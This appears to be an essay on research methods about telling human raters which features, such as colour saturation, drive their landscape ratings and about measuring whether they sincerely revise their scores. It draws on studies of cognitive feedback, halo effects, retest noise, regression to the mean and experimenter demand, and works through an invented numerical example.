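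The wording of the disclosure also matters. "Saturation predicts your ratings" only describes a rater's scores, whereas "Saturation biased your ratings" also says they were wrong. That is for the rater to decide, and saying it invites her to comply by lowering her scores. *Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined studies in which people learnt that someone was about to try to persuade them. The warnings seemed to threaten either people's attitudes or their self-image. People bolstered their own views and resisted on topics that mattered to them, but on less involving topics they moved towards the persuader's position before hearing the appeal.

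The word "biased" in a disclosure about saturation could make a keen photographer defend her scores, or make a paid rater with no stake in landscapes give way at once, even though the disclosure isn't an attempt at persuasion. We would learn little about the pictures from either reaction.

Neutral wording can still be specific, and specific information seems to work better. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, a detailed explanation of how outdated information continues to affect people reduced their reliance on it more than a general reminder that people don't always check facts before spreading them did. Some of the influence remained even after the detailed warning.

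A disclosure for the saturation example might read:

> You scored 160 landscapes. We measured several features of each picture and looked for the ones that went with your higher and lower scores. One was saturation, or how intense the colours are. Here is a landscape you have not rated, in a muted version and a vivid version. When two pictures were similar in the other features we measured, you tended to give the more saturated one a higher score. We estimate that the gap between a fairly muted picture and a fairly vivid one was about 1.6 points out of 10, and probably between 1.0 and 2.2. Saturation explains only part of your scores, and we do not know whether it was the reason for them. Some people think strong colour is a good reason to like a landscape, and others do not. You will now see the pictures again. Please give each one the score you think it deserves, whether or not it is the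 same as before.

The text mentions people who value strong colour because a rater can't freely endorse a driver if she thinks only someone with bad taste would. It also doesn't tell her to ignore saturation, because that would test whether she can remove the driver, and the analyst first wants to know whether she would choose to.

### What judges do with their own weights

For decades, judgment researchers have given people cognitive feedback, which includes showing them their own weights. Youmans and Stone (2005), in *To thy own self be true*, used nearly the same sequence as the re-rating test. Participants guessed the incomes of people who had answered the General Social Survey, received feedback, and then made the same judgments again. Feedback about their own way of judging had little effect by itself. Task information, which in such studies means how the features relate to the right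 answer, made the guesses more accurate, mainly because participants spread their guesses less widely and judged more consistently. Both kinds of feedback together produced the largest gains.

An earlier experiment was more discouraging. In *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information* (Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues, 1992), people who saw only their own weights never did better than people who got no feedback. Adding those weights to information about the task didn't help either.

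An equation from this research explains why someone's own weights might be of so little use. In the form given by Durbin (1991), in *Reducing the Effect of Irrelevant Information with Cognitive Feedback*, it is:

achievement = G × Rₑ × Rₛ

Achievement is the correlation between a person's judgments and the right answers. Rₑ measures how well the features predict the right answers, G measures how closely the person's weights match the best possible ones, and Rₛ measures how consistently the person applies their weights. If Rₑ is 0.9, G is 0.8 and Rₛ is 0.7, achievement is about 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.50. A judge who learns that she gives education a large weight when guessing incomes still doesn't know whether that weight is too large, so there is no particular reason to expect G to rise.

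Unlike income, taste in landscapes has no correct answer, so achievement, G and Rₑ can't be calculated and only consistency can. This makes the discouraging results less relevant here. They show that people didn't become more accurate, which would also happen if people changed their weights in no useful direction. A rater of landscapes also may not need information about the task, because she can decide for herself how much saturation should count, but if she has no opinion on that, the disclosure doesn't give her a target.

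The analyst could instead tell raters that the generator has been making its landscapes more saturated because saturated ones score well. Some raters would want to know this before endorsing saturation's influence on their ratings. But telling them also suggests that something has gone wrong, so it is better to collect the new ratings before asking about the generator's behaviour.

Cognitive feedback has had some success against irrelevant information. Durbin's participants made judgments using a set of features, some of them irrelevant. Those who received feedback did better on achievement, consistency and the match between their weights and the best weights. However, the feedback also covered a committee's decision policy and the outcomes of decisions, so the improvement may not have come from participants seeing their own weights.

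Durbin also describes a study by Gaeth and Shanteau in which trained agriculture students judged the texture of soil. Moisture influenced their judgments even though it is irrelevant to texture. Training through lectures or interactive exercises reduced this influence and improved accuracy, and a follow-up found that the benefit lasted a year. But the students needed training, whereas landscape raters would get only a few sentences. The students also had a reason to discount moisture, since damp and dry soil can have the same texture. Landscape raters have no comparable reason to discount vividness, because nobody can show that a vivid valley and a muted one are equally beautiful.

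*Cognitive Feedback in GDSS* (Sengupta and Te'eni, 1993), a study of software for group decisions, may be the closest work to a matter of taste. Its running example is rating job applicants, which the paper describes as a task with no recognisable correct answer. In the experiment, 15 groups of three received feedback about how they were deciding and 15 did not. As the members' ways of judging grew more alike, those with feedback kept better control, meaning they applied their own weights more consistently.

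They wanted to prevent a problem that earlier researchers had found. People who change how they judge tend to rely less on the old features before they have learnt to use new ones systematically, so their judgments become erratic for a while. A rater who stops rewarding saturation may go through the same stage. Her second scores could depend less on saturation but be noisier, and not yet reflect the light and mood she says she cares about. Practising on a few extra landscapes before the re-rating might help.

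The experiment also gives a reason not to show raters one another's weights. Convergence is useful in a hiring committee, but in a study of taste it could mean that people are copying each other.

### Disowning a driver without removing it

Some raters will say that saturation should not have affected their scores and then give much the same scores again. They may be sincere. An experiment on the halo effect, in which an overall impression of someone affects judgments of their particular qualities, shows that people can find it hard to notice what drives their judgments and hard to accept it.

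Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed each of 118 students one of two seven-minute interviews with the same lecturer, a Belgian who spoke English with an accent. He was warm and respectful towards students in one interview and cold and distrustful in the other, where he said he gave weekly quizzes because he couldn't otherwise trust students to do the reading. Students rated how much they liked him on an eight-point scale, and the average was 5.48 for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one.

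The students then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, and most who saw the cold version found it irritating. About half of the warm group liked his accent, while the overwhelming majority of the cold group found it irritating. To check that he hadn't smiled more in one interview, Nisbett and Wilson showed the tapes without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both.

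The students did not realise that how much they liked the lecturer had changed their ratings of his qualities. Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of them about this, and most said it had made no difference. They asked another 56 whether his qualities had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version believed that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less, when in fact liking him less had lowered their ratings of those qualities.

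In conversation afterwards, the researchers pressed the students on whether their overall impression of the lecturer had influenced them, and most still denied it, some heatedly. One said she had judged the lecturer's appearance before he spoke "and then I stuck with it". The debriefing didn't faze them either, and Nisbett and Wilson suggest this was probably because each student assumed that it applied to everyone else. The students did not rate the lecturer again, so the experiment can't show whether anyone who accepted the explanation could have acted on it. But it does suggest that raters may not believe a disclosure. Personal evidence, such as a chart of a rater's own scores, would be harder to dismiss than a description of what people generally do.

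In *The Halo Effect Revisited: Forewarned Is Not Forearmed* (1981), Wetzel, Wilson and Kort tested whether warning people about the halo effect would protect them from it, and found that participants who had been warned still showed the effect.

Prompting people to think analytically has worked better. *Reducing the Halo Effect by Stimulating Analytic Thinking* reports that an irrelevant trait swayed participants less after they did visual reasoning puzzles or a writing task meant to prompt such thinking. Using this method before people re-rate landscapes would be risky, because thinking analytically may change what they enjoy as well as how well they resist a driver.

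Nisbett and Wilson advised distrusting even honest people who say they can judge independently, and they had in mind rules such as blind review, in which the judge never learns who wrote the work. If a rater disowns the influence of saturation, the analyst can likewise set all the landscapes to the same saturation and have her score those versions. She then doesn't have to ignore saturation, because it no longer differs between the pictures. If her ranking changes a lot and she prefers the new one, she was sincere in disowning saturation and had only lacked a way to act on it.

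The analyst can also adjust the rater's scores for her. With a weight of 0.8, a landscape two standard deviations above the average saturation has gained about 1.6 points, so a 9 becomes a 7.4. The rater can then say whether the adjusted ranking suits her better than the original. This is safe only if the analyst has established that saturation affects her scores. Otherwise the adjustment may also remove points she gave because she likes sunsets.

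### Correcting by guesswork

A rater who tries to correct her own scores has to guess at that arithmetic. According to a 1994 review by the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke, people can correct a judgment successfully only if they know that something unwanted has affected it, want to correct it, know the direction and size of the effect, and can adjust their response. A disclosure meets the first of these conditions and part of the third. Even if the rater knows the size of the effect, she still has to judge by eye how saturated each landscape is.

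In the studies that Wilson and Brekke reviewed, making people more aware of an influence sometimes removed it, sometimes led them to correct too little or too much, and sometimes changed nothing, according to a passage quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010).

A little algebra shows what this means for the landscapes. Suppose a rater's original weight on saturation is w, and she takes off c points for each standard deviation of saturation. Then:

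new weight = w − c

If w is 0.8 and she takes off 0.5, a weight of 0.3 remains and she has under-corrected. If she takes off 1.2, the new weight is −0.4 and she now penalises vivid landscapes, although she only meant to stop rewarding them. Another rater, whose original weight was zero, might hear that people generally favour saturation and take off 0.5 just in case. Her weight would then be −0.5, because she corrected for a bias she never had. This is another reason to tell raters about their own weights rather than group averages.

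People can over-correct when they notice an influence on their judgment. When kindness is already on people's minds, they usually judge a stranger to be kinder than they otherwise would. Econlib's passage describes experiments in which people who realised that kind thoughts had come to mind for an arbitrary reason adjusted so far that they judged the stranger less kind than they normally would have. An analyst who saw a similar reversal with saturation might conclude that the rater had discovered a dislike of strong colour, when she had only over-corrected.

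Duane Wegener and Richard Petty's flexible correction model explains why the results vary so much. People have theories about what influences their judgments and in which direction. They adjust the opposite way, by an amount that depends on how strong they think the influence was, even if their theory is wrong. Petty and Wegener (1993), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, questioned an assumption researchers had often made, that context pulls judgments towards itself and correction pushes them away. They studied correction for contrast, in which context pushes judgments away from itself. A misty lake can look drab after ten tropical beaches, and a rater who suspects this might raise its score.

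Sometimes correction works well. Petty, Wegener and White (1998) found that the likeability of a persuasive message's source affected people's attitudes, but this effect disappeared when people were asked to remove any bias from their judgments. The request did not make the quality of the arguments matter more, which suggests that people adjusted their conclusions without scrutinising the message more closely. Raters could likewise stop rewarding saturation without looking any harder at the landscapes. Even if the effect vanishes on average, some raters may correct too little and others too much, so the analyst should look at each rater's new weight as well as the average.

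People also seem to correct their liking for things they have seen repeatedly. Repetition tends to make people like an image more, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Robert Bornstein and Paul D'Agostino proposed that a familiar image is easier to take in and that people mistake this ease for liking. If people know they have seen the image before, they can attribute some of the ease to repetition and discount it. In line with this, Bornstein and D'Agostino reported in 1992 that repetition increased liking more for images shown too briefly to recognise than for images people had seen clearly.

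Raters in the re-rating test know they are seeing the landscapes a second time, and may discount some of their liking for that reason rather than because of saturation. The retest baseline controls for this, since people who hear no disclosure would discount in the same way.

### Before or after the experience

The timing of a disclosure can matter as much as its content. Lee, Frederick and Ariely (2006), in *Try it, you'll like it*, asked pub customers to compare ordinary beer with "MIT brew", the same beer with a few drops of balsamic vinegar. One group never learnt about the vinegar, another learnt before tasting, and a third learnt after tasting but before saying which beer they preferred.

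About 60% of tasters who were never told about the vinegar preferred the beer that contained it, although 80% of a separate sample expected vinegar to make beer taste worse. Telling tasters after they had tried the beer reduced this preference only slightly, while telling them beforehand reduced it considerably. If tasters had simply marked the beer down for containing vinegar, the timing should have made little difference. The more natural explanation is that knowing about the vinegar changed how the beer tasted to them.

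Williams (2007), in *The Effects of Expectations on Perception*, doubted that the study had settled this. The name "MIT brew" might have raised the expectations of customers who didn't know what was in it, and people expecting vinegar might have swallowed quickly to avoid the taste. He ran his own version at a free lemonade stand in Somerville, Massachusetts, calling both drinks "samples of lemonade". Seventy-five people chose between regular and slightly diluted lemonade. The diluted one was chosen by 50% of those who learnt nothing about the dilution, 53.8% of those who learnt about it beforehand and 60% of those who learnt about it afterwards. None of the differences was statistically significant.

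The lemonade study was small, and by chance only five men were in the group that learnt afterwards. Diluted lemonade may also appeal to someone jogging on a hot day, whereas vinegar in beer sounds bad to most people. The two studies are compatible if timing matters mainly when the information is off-putting, which is another reason to describe saturation neutrally.

In the re-rating test, raters see each landscape once before the disclosure and once after it. The disclosure may therefore change how a landscape looks to a rater the second time, even if it would not have changed her verdict on the first look. To distinguish a changed look from a changed verdict, the analyst could ask for revised scores twice. Right after the disclosure, the rater would read a short reminder of each landscape, such as "the lake with the red boat", and revise any scores she wants to. Then she would see the landscapes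 again and rate them afresh. A score that drops only at the second stage suggests that the picture now looks different to her. Raters couldn't reliably remember 160 landscapes for the first stage, so a dozen would be more realistic.

Williams's pilot study ran into another problem with disclosing after the experience. Many people blurted out which lemonade they preferred before he could tell them the difference, even when he had asked them to wait. He solved this by not revealing the question in advance. The re-rating test can't avoid the problem this way, because every rater must commit to a score before disclosure. Some may repeat that score to avoid seeming inconsistent. Hiding the first scores and letting people answer in private should reduce that pressure, though a rater will still remember giving the lurid valley a 9.

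If she gives it a 9 again, she may have considered the disclosure and decided that saturation is a good reason to like a landscape. She may also have disbelieved it, as the students disbelieved their debriefing, or tried to correct her score and failed. An unchanged rating does not by itself show endorsement, so the analyst needs to ask her whether she thinks the disclosure is true of her, whether saturation is an acceptable reason for a high score, and whether she tried to change anything.

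## Measuring how far ratings change

A changed score is at least as hard to interpret as an unchanged one, because some of the change is retest noise. The analyst has to know how much noise to expect.

### How much ratings change on their own

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions. Ten of them came back three days later and compared the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better, though with so few people this difference could be due to chance.

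Participants who agree with themselves 68% of the time may still have perfectly stable preferences. Suppose someone has an 80% chance of choosing answer A each time she sees a certain pair. She will choose A twice with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and B twice with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so she will agree with herself 68% of the time. Her vote will change the other 32% of the time without any disclosure, so if 30% of such votes flipped after a disclosure, that would not be evidence that the disclosure had any effect.

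Moral judgments seem a little steadier. *Moral Change or Noise?* followed 404 people over three to five sessions as they decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, and on average participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time. They were less consistent on pairs that involved more trade-offs.

*XPASS-Vis* (Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues, 2026) provides the retest data closest to the landscape example. In the study, 129 people rated artworks, fashion photographs and one-minute landscape videos on a seven-point scale, with 12 items of each kind appearing twice. The correlation between first and second ratings was 0.57 for art, 0.58 for fashion and 0.59 for landscapes. Landscape ratings changed by an average of 0.71 points, up or down, and artwork ratings by 0.80. Typical raters are probably less consistent,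 because Hayashi and colleagues excluded people whose repeated ratings differed unusually widely.

Other studies of pictures report moderate to high consistency. Vessel, Pasqualette and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Relevance Predicts the Aesthetic Appeal of Real and Synthetic Artworks*, estimated that 75% of the variation in their participants' ratings of artworks was repeatable. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) reports only moderate agreement for one person who re-rated AI-generated images after six months, with a weighted kappa of 0.54 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The disagreements seemed to come from a shift in how sensitive the person was to errors of representation, so over a gap that long, some apparent noise may be a real change in standards.

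Ratings can also move in one direction without a disclosure. In *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, people rated paintings before and after comparing them in pairs. The paintings' average scores in the two rounds correlated at 0.92, so their order hardly changed, but the overall average rose from −0.32 to 0.56. The size of the rise varied by artist. If an analyst had disclosed something between the two rounds, they might have attributed all of these changes to the disclosure.

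Retest noise varies a lot with the scale, the pictures and the time between rounds. Analysts therefore have to measure it in their own raters, over the same interval, rather than use a figure from another study.

### Regression to the mean

Noise causes more trouble when an analyst picks out extreme scores. *The need to control for regression to the mean* gives the example of blood pressure. If doctors measure a group of patients twice, those with the most extreme first readings will tend to be closer to the average the second time, even without treatment. Some of the first readings were extreme partly by chance, which is unlikely to affect the same patients in the same way again.

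When scores have the same average and spread in both rounds, the expected second score is:

expected second score = average + r × (first score − average)

Here r is the correlation between the two rounds. Suppose a rater's average is 6 and she gives a vividly coloured valley a 9. If r is 0.59, as it was for the landscape videos, we should expect her to give the valley about 7.8 next time. An analyst who re-tested only her favourite vivid landscapes would see their ratings fall by more than a point each and might wrongly conclude that she had come to dislike saturated colours.

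Driver weights also regress toward the mean. An analyst can easily cause this by telling each rater about the feature with the largest estimated weight in her ratings, because that estimate is likely to be too high. If the average weight on saturation is 0.5 and true weights vary between people as much as assumed earlier, a rater whose estimate after 21 ratings is 1.2 would on average get a second estimate of about 0.82, even if her taste had not changed. With 160 ratings in each round, the second estimate would average about 1.10.

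*Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that without an equivalent comparison group, people easily mistake regression to the mean for a programme's effect. In the re-rating test, the analyst should therefore choose the drivers first and then decide at random which raters hear about them. The raters who hear nothing will show the same regression, so the analyst can subtract their change in ratings from that of the raters who were told.

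### A warning from the free-choice paradigm

Psychologists spent decades on a similar measurement problem in the free-choice paradigm, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. People rate or rank some items, choose between two that they placed close together, and then rate or rank everything again. The chosen item usually rises and the rejected one falls. Researchers call this spreading, and the usual explanation was that people change their preferences to match their choices to avoid the discomfort of having given something up.

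Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that spreading can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose Jane and John both rank a Monet print seventh and a Kandinsky ninth, and then Jane chooses the Monet and John the Kandinsky. Because rankings are noisy, the choices give us more information about what each of them liked all along. We should expect Jane to put the Monet further ahead next time and John to move the Kandinsky up, because their second rankings will also reflect those preferences. A researcher who treats the difference between them as an effect of choosing overlooks that the choice itself depended on their taste.

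Chen and Risen tested this with 80 students and 15 art prints. Half chose between their seventh and ninth prints before ranking all the prints again, as in the usual design. The others chose after the second ranking. Among those who chose first, the places the chosen print gained and the rejected print lost added up to 2.20 on average. Among those who chose afterwards, the total was 1.75, even though their choice could not have affected either ranking. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

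In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would receive the print they chose. Spreading was 1.94 places among those who chose before re-ranking and 0.94 among those who chose afterwards (p = 0.06). Choosing may have increased the spreading, but about half of it appeared even when students re-ranked before choosing. The first experiment provides another measure of retest noise. Among the 40 students who re-ranked before making the critical choice, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.86, and none gave exactly the same ranking twice.

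Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that noisy ratings and stable preferences always produce spreading in this design. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the proof is wrong because it ignores regression to the mean. It assumes that if someone first rates one item D points above another, the expected gap in the second round is also D.

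One of their examples shows the error. Suppose a person's true rating of one item is 1, 2 or 3, her true rating of another is 2, 3 or 4, and noise can move each reported rating by at most one point. If she reports 0 for the first item and 5 for the second, her true ratings must be 1 and 4, and noise has pushed the reports apart. The gap between her reported ratings is 5 points, but the expected gap when she rates the items again is 3.

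Regression can work against spreading. In simulations of people with fixed preferences, Alós-Ferrer and Shi found positive spreading when the two items began with equal or nearly equal ratings, and negative when the initial gap was larger. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, spreading must be positive when the two ratings start equal.

They still accept that the free-choice design is flawed, because it can show an average change in people whose preferences never changed. They disagree about how much of the older research still holds. They think its consistently positive results remain informative, and they cite an experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues in which participants wrongly believed they had made a choice. The researchers had assigned the "chosen" items, so the items could not reveal the participants' preferences, yet spreading still appeared. Chen and Risen's experiments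 don't depend on the faulty proof either, so noise probably explains some of the classic effect and choosing explains some of the rest.

An analyst could make the same mistake in the re-rating test by comparing how far the weight on saturation fell among raters who endorse it and raters who disown it. Someone who disowns saturation may always have cared less about it than her first ratings suggested, in which case the weight she gives it would fall in the second round without any change of mind. Chen and Risen's solution works here too. Raters in the comparison group can re-rate first, then hear the true disclosure and say whether they endorse or disown saturation. The analyst can then compare disowners who knew about saturation's influence when they re-rated with disowners who did not.

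### Why the driver weight is the best measure

The main measure should be the change in the weight of the disclosed driver:

revision = w₂ − w₁

The revision is w₂ − w₁, where w₁ is the weight estimated from the first ratings and w₂ is the weight estimated from the second. If the weight on saturation goes from 0.60 to 0.30, the revision is −0.30.

Counting how many ratings changed is simpler but worse. The count depends heavily on the scale, since almost every score will move on a 100-point slider and far fewer will on a three-point scale. It also ignores direction, so it includes changes that leave a rater's weight on saturation the same, such as lowering every score by a point, or lowering one vivid landscape by a point and raising an equally vivid one by a point.

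A count of changed ratings can also miss real revisions. If the weight on saturation falls from 0.60 to 0.30, the rating of a landscape one standard deviation above average in saturation drops by only 0.3 points. If raters have to give whole numbers, most of their scores could stay the same even though saturation now matters half as much.

*Moral Change or Noise?* recorded changed answers and also fitted a separate model to each person's decisions in every session, then checked how well each person's models matched across sessions. People with unstable answers usually had unstable models too, but 55 people had relatively unstable answers and stable models, and 49 had relatively stable answers and unstable models. Some of the instability in the models must come from estimating each one from only 60 decisions.

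Estimates of how a person judges can be much more consistent than the judgments themselves. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) reanalysed data from 1,682 people who had arranged photographs of faces by how similar the personalities seemed. Two halves of a person's arrangements correlated at only 0.32 on average. But when Higashi's model estimated each person's way of judging separately from two sets of arrangements, the two estimates agreed at 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. The comparison slightly favours the model, which also learns from other people's judgments, and the data are about personality judgments of faces rather than judgments of beauty.

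The change in weight can also mislead. If a rater uses a narrower range of scores in the second round, all of her weights shrink, including those on features nobody mentioned, so the analyst should report the other weights too. A fall in the weight on saturation alone suggests that she changed how she treats saturation, while a similar proportional fall in every weight suggests that she compressed her scale. When raters choose between two images, a rater who only becomes less consistent will also appear to have smaller weights on every feature.

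Averages can hide revisions when people have opposite tastes. In one large set of art ratings that Higashi analysed, raters differed mainly in how far they preferred abstract or figurative work, and 28% of them fell on the opposite side from the average rater. If everyone in such a group decided to give abstraction less influence, negative weights would rise towards zero and positive weights would fall towards it, so the average might barely move. Opposite tastes are not always this common, and the participants in XPASS-Vis, who rated some of the same artworks, differed much less.

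The analyst can count any movement of a weight towards zero as a reduction, whether the original weight was positive or negative. The analyst should estimate the sign from a separate batch of first-round ratings. Otherwise some people will be assigned the wrong sign by chance, and regression to the mean will look like revision.

### Three groups and two sets of pictures

After the first ratings, the analyst randomly assigns each rater to one of three groups:

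- **No disclosure.** Raters read something neutral of the same length, such as a description of how the researchers collected the pictures. They show how much weights change anyway.
- **True disclosure.** Raters learn that saturation predicts their ratings.
- **False disclosure.** Raters hear the same thing about a feature that does not predict their ratings, such as the height of the horizon. They show how far people change their scores when they only believe that a feature matters.

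All three groups should answer the same questions before re-rating, because questions can change a driver weight. Vessel and colleagues had participants rate 148 artworks for appeal and then for how relevant each was to their own lives and identities. Afterwards, participants rated 20 of the artworks again. On sliders from 0 to 1, the slope linking relevance to appeal was 0.36 in the first round and 0.62 in the second. Vessel and colleagues suggest that asking about relevance had drawn attention to it. Some of the rise may be due to which 20 artworks they repeated, but a rise of that size would obscure many plausible effects of disclosure.

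The true and false disclosures should also match in wording, the size of the claimed effect and how easy the feature is to see. A chart of a rater's own scores would make the true disclosure about saturation more convincing, but no accurate chart could support the false one about the horizon. To keep the disclosures matched, the analyst has to leave the chart out for both groups or fabricate one for the false group, and leaving it out seems better.

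The pictures that the false-disclosure group re-rates also vary in saturation, which allows another check. If this group's weight on saturation falls more than it does without disclosure, then being told about any feature makes people rate differently, perhaps because they start to inspect the pictures instead of just looking at them.

Each group should re-rate some old landscapes and rate some new ones. The old ones show whether people would revise the judgments that trained the generator. They also make the measurement more precise. If a rater loves one picture because it looks like her home town, that liking affects both of her scores for it and largely cancels out when the analyst subtracts one weight from the other. But she may remember her old scores and repeat them. She has no earlier scores for the new landscapes, so her ratings of those show whether the disclosure changed how she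 judges in general.

The two sets need similar ranges of saturation and subject matter. Half of the raters should start with set A and see set B as the new pictures, and the other half should do the reverse. Otherwise a difference between the sets could be mistaken for a change in the raters. If the weight on saturation falls for new pictures but not old ones, raters may be sticking to their earlier scores. If it falls only for old pictures, they may have corrected particular scores without changing their standard.

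False disclosure deceives people about their own taste, so the analyst has to debrief them afterwards. Each person in that group should be told that the statement about the horizon was untrue of them, be shown what actually predicted their ratings, and be allowed to withdraw their data. A general remark that some participants received inaccurate information isn't enough, since people tend to assume that such remarks apply to others. An ethics committee would also want to know why a study without deception could not answer the question.

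### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. They are average weights in rating points, measured on the same set of old landscapes:

| Feature | What raters heard | First weight | Second weight | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Nothing | 0.60 | 0.56 | −0.04 |
| Saturation | True disclosure | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Horizon height | Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Horizon height | False disclosure | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

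The weight on saturation fell by 0.30 after the true disclosure, but 0.04 of that would have happened anyway:

effect of true disclosure = −0.30 − (−0.04) = −0.26

People who heard about the horizon started to mark down pictures with high horizons, although horizon height had never affected their ratings. This resembles the over-correction of a rater who tries to remove a bias she never had:

effect of false disclosure = −0.10 − 0.00 = −0.10

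Subtracting the second effect from the first leaves the part of the revision that depends on the disclosure being true:

remaining revision = −0.26 − (−0.10) = −0.16

So a little over half of the original fall of 0.30 survives both subtractions.

Each subtraction also makes the result less certain. Suppose every revision in the table has a standard error of 0.04 and the errors are independent. The effect of the true disclosure combines two revisions, so its standard error is √(0.04² + 0.04²), or about 0.057, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.37 to −0.15. The remaining revision combines all four, so its standard error is √(4 × 0.04²) = 0.08, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.00.

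The first interval leaves little doubt that the disclosure changed the ratings. The second is compatible with a remaining revision twice as large as the estimate, or with almost none. A study can therefore be large enough to show that disclosure has an effect but too small to show that the effect goes beyond what a false disclosure produces. Doubling the number of raters in each group would narrow the second interval to about −0.27 to −0.05 and give the study roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true remaining revision of −0.16.

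Suppose each rater scores 160 new landscapes per round, with the noise assumed earlier for a 0 to 10 scale, and raters' true revisions have a standard deviation of 0.3. A standard error of 0.04 then requires about 90 raters per group, and doubling the size of each group brings the total to about 540 people. If each person scored only 21 landscapes per round, the smaller study would need about 300 raters per group. Re-rating old landscapes would require fewer people because some of the noise cancels out.

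The figure of −0.16 also depends on the assumption that people comply equally with true and false disclosures. If they don't, a larger sample won't correct the error. A rater who knows she has never cared about horizons may not believe a false disclosure that they influence her ratings. The false-disclosure group would then show too little compliance, and the analyst would subtract too little. The same would happen if people complied by roughly halving the influence of whatever feature the researcher named, because halving a weight of zero doesn't change it.

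The error could go the other way if horizons are easier to judge by eye than saturation, because people who wanted to comply could do so more thoroughly when told about the horizon. Before the study, the analyst can ask a separate group how believable each disclosure is and how easily its members can see each feature. Telling different raters about different false features would also show how much the answer depends on choosing the horizon.

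## Separating real revision from compliance with the experimenter

Raters may not comply equally with true and false disclosures, so an analyst also needs other ways to estimate how much of a revision is compliance, and ways to reduce that compliance.

### Why the test invites compliance

Neutral wording helps, but a rater can still guess from the procedure that the researcher wants her to change her scores. A researcher who was happy with them would be unlikely to tell her what drives them, show her the same landscapes again and invite her to change her mind.

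The psychologist Martin Orne called such hints demand characteristics. In 1962 he defined them as "the totality of cues which convey an experimental hypothesis to the subject", including rumours about the study, the way researchers recruit for it and the experimenter's manner. According to Simply Psychology's *Demand Characteristics In Psychology*, people who notice the hints may conform to them without realising it. Orne had seen how cooperative participants could be when he looked for a task so pointless that they would refuse it. He had them work through stacks of sums and tear up each finished sheet, and they carried on for hours.

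Orne also suggested an easy check: describe the experiment to people who aren't taking part and ask how they would behave. If most say they would mark down the vivid landscapes, the disclosure probably makes it too obvious what the researcher wants. But this would only show that people can guess what the researcher wants, and they might not go along with it.

Raters may also do the opposite and repeat their old scores to look consistent or to defend their taste. Survey researchers disagree about how much asking the same question twice distorts the answers. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston concluded in 2021 that asking twice was mostly safe. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* objects that this conclusion rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly professional survey respondents.

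The two pressures can also hide each other. Suppose ten raters lower their scores only to please the researcher, while ten others change their minds but keep their old scores out of pride. The average revision will look the same as if the first ten had sincerely revised and the other ten had sincerely stood by their scores, and an analyst who read it that way would be wrong about all twenty.

### How large demand effects usually are

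One way to find out how far people will go to please a researcher is to tell them what the researcher expects. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, turned this into a method. They deliberately led some participants to believe that the researchers expected a high answer and others that they expected a low one. If these statements are at least as strong as the hints in an ordinary experiment, then:

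average after "we expect low" ≤ average without any demand ≤ average after "we expect high"

De Quidt and colleagues ran seven preregistered experiments with around 19,000 participants. Across 11 classic tasks, the bounds on demand effects averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which they take as a sign that typical demand effects are modest.

Survey experiments support the same conclusion. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, replicated five political science designs with more than 12,000 participants and found no sign that people were helping to confirm the researchers' hypothesis. Even paying participants to match the researchers' expectations didn't reliably change their answers. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports a similar result from 2,254 people, some of whom received explicit hints about what the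 researchers expected.

These results may be less reassuring than they look. *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, discusses the researcher Gaurav Sood's objection that people who skim the instructions will miss a stated hypothesis and so can't comply with it. The re-rating test needs people who read the disclosure closely enough to understand it, and those people could comply.

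The broadest summary is *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, which combines 252 effects from 52 studies that manipulated what participants heard about the hypothesis. On average, people moved towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations. But the effects varied so much that a new study could plausibly find a shift anywhere from 0.89 towards the hypothesis to 0.46 away from it. The possibility of a shift away fits the idea that some people resist.

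To apply these figures to landscapes, suppose raters' true weights on saturation have a standard deviation of 0.4, as assumed earlier, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.16. The estimated weights then have a standard deviation of about 0.43. A demand effect of 0.13 standard deviations would lower the average weight by 0.06, and one of 0.21 would lower it by 0.09. If the average weight fell by 0.30 in total, most of the fall would remain after subtracting either effect. However, an effect of 0.89 standard deviations would lower it by 0.38, more than the entire fall.

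The analyst should measure compliance in the same study rather than subtract the average from earlier studies, because compliance could well be greater for taste. Most of those studies are economic games and political surveys, where people have money at stake or opinions they already hold. A rater who moves a landscape from 8 to 7 loses nothing, and she may not feel sure that it was an 8 in the first place.

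De Quidt and colleagues' method is fairly easy to adapt. After the disclosure, one group of raters reads that the researchers expect lower scores for vivid landscapes, and another reads that they expect higher scores. Suppose the weight on saturation changes by −0.36 in the first group and −0.22 in the second, compared with −0.04 among raters who are told nothing. Subtracting the −0.04 puts the effect of the disclosure between −0.32 and −0.18, so at least 0.18 of the fall would not be due to compliance.

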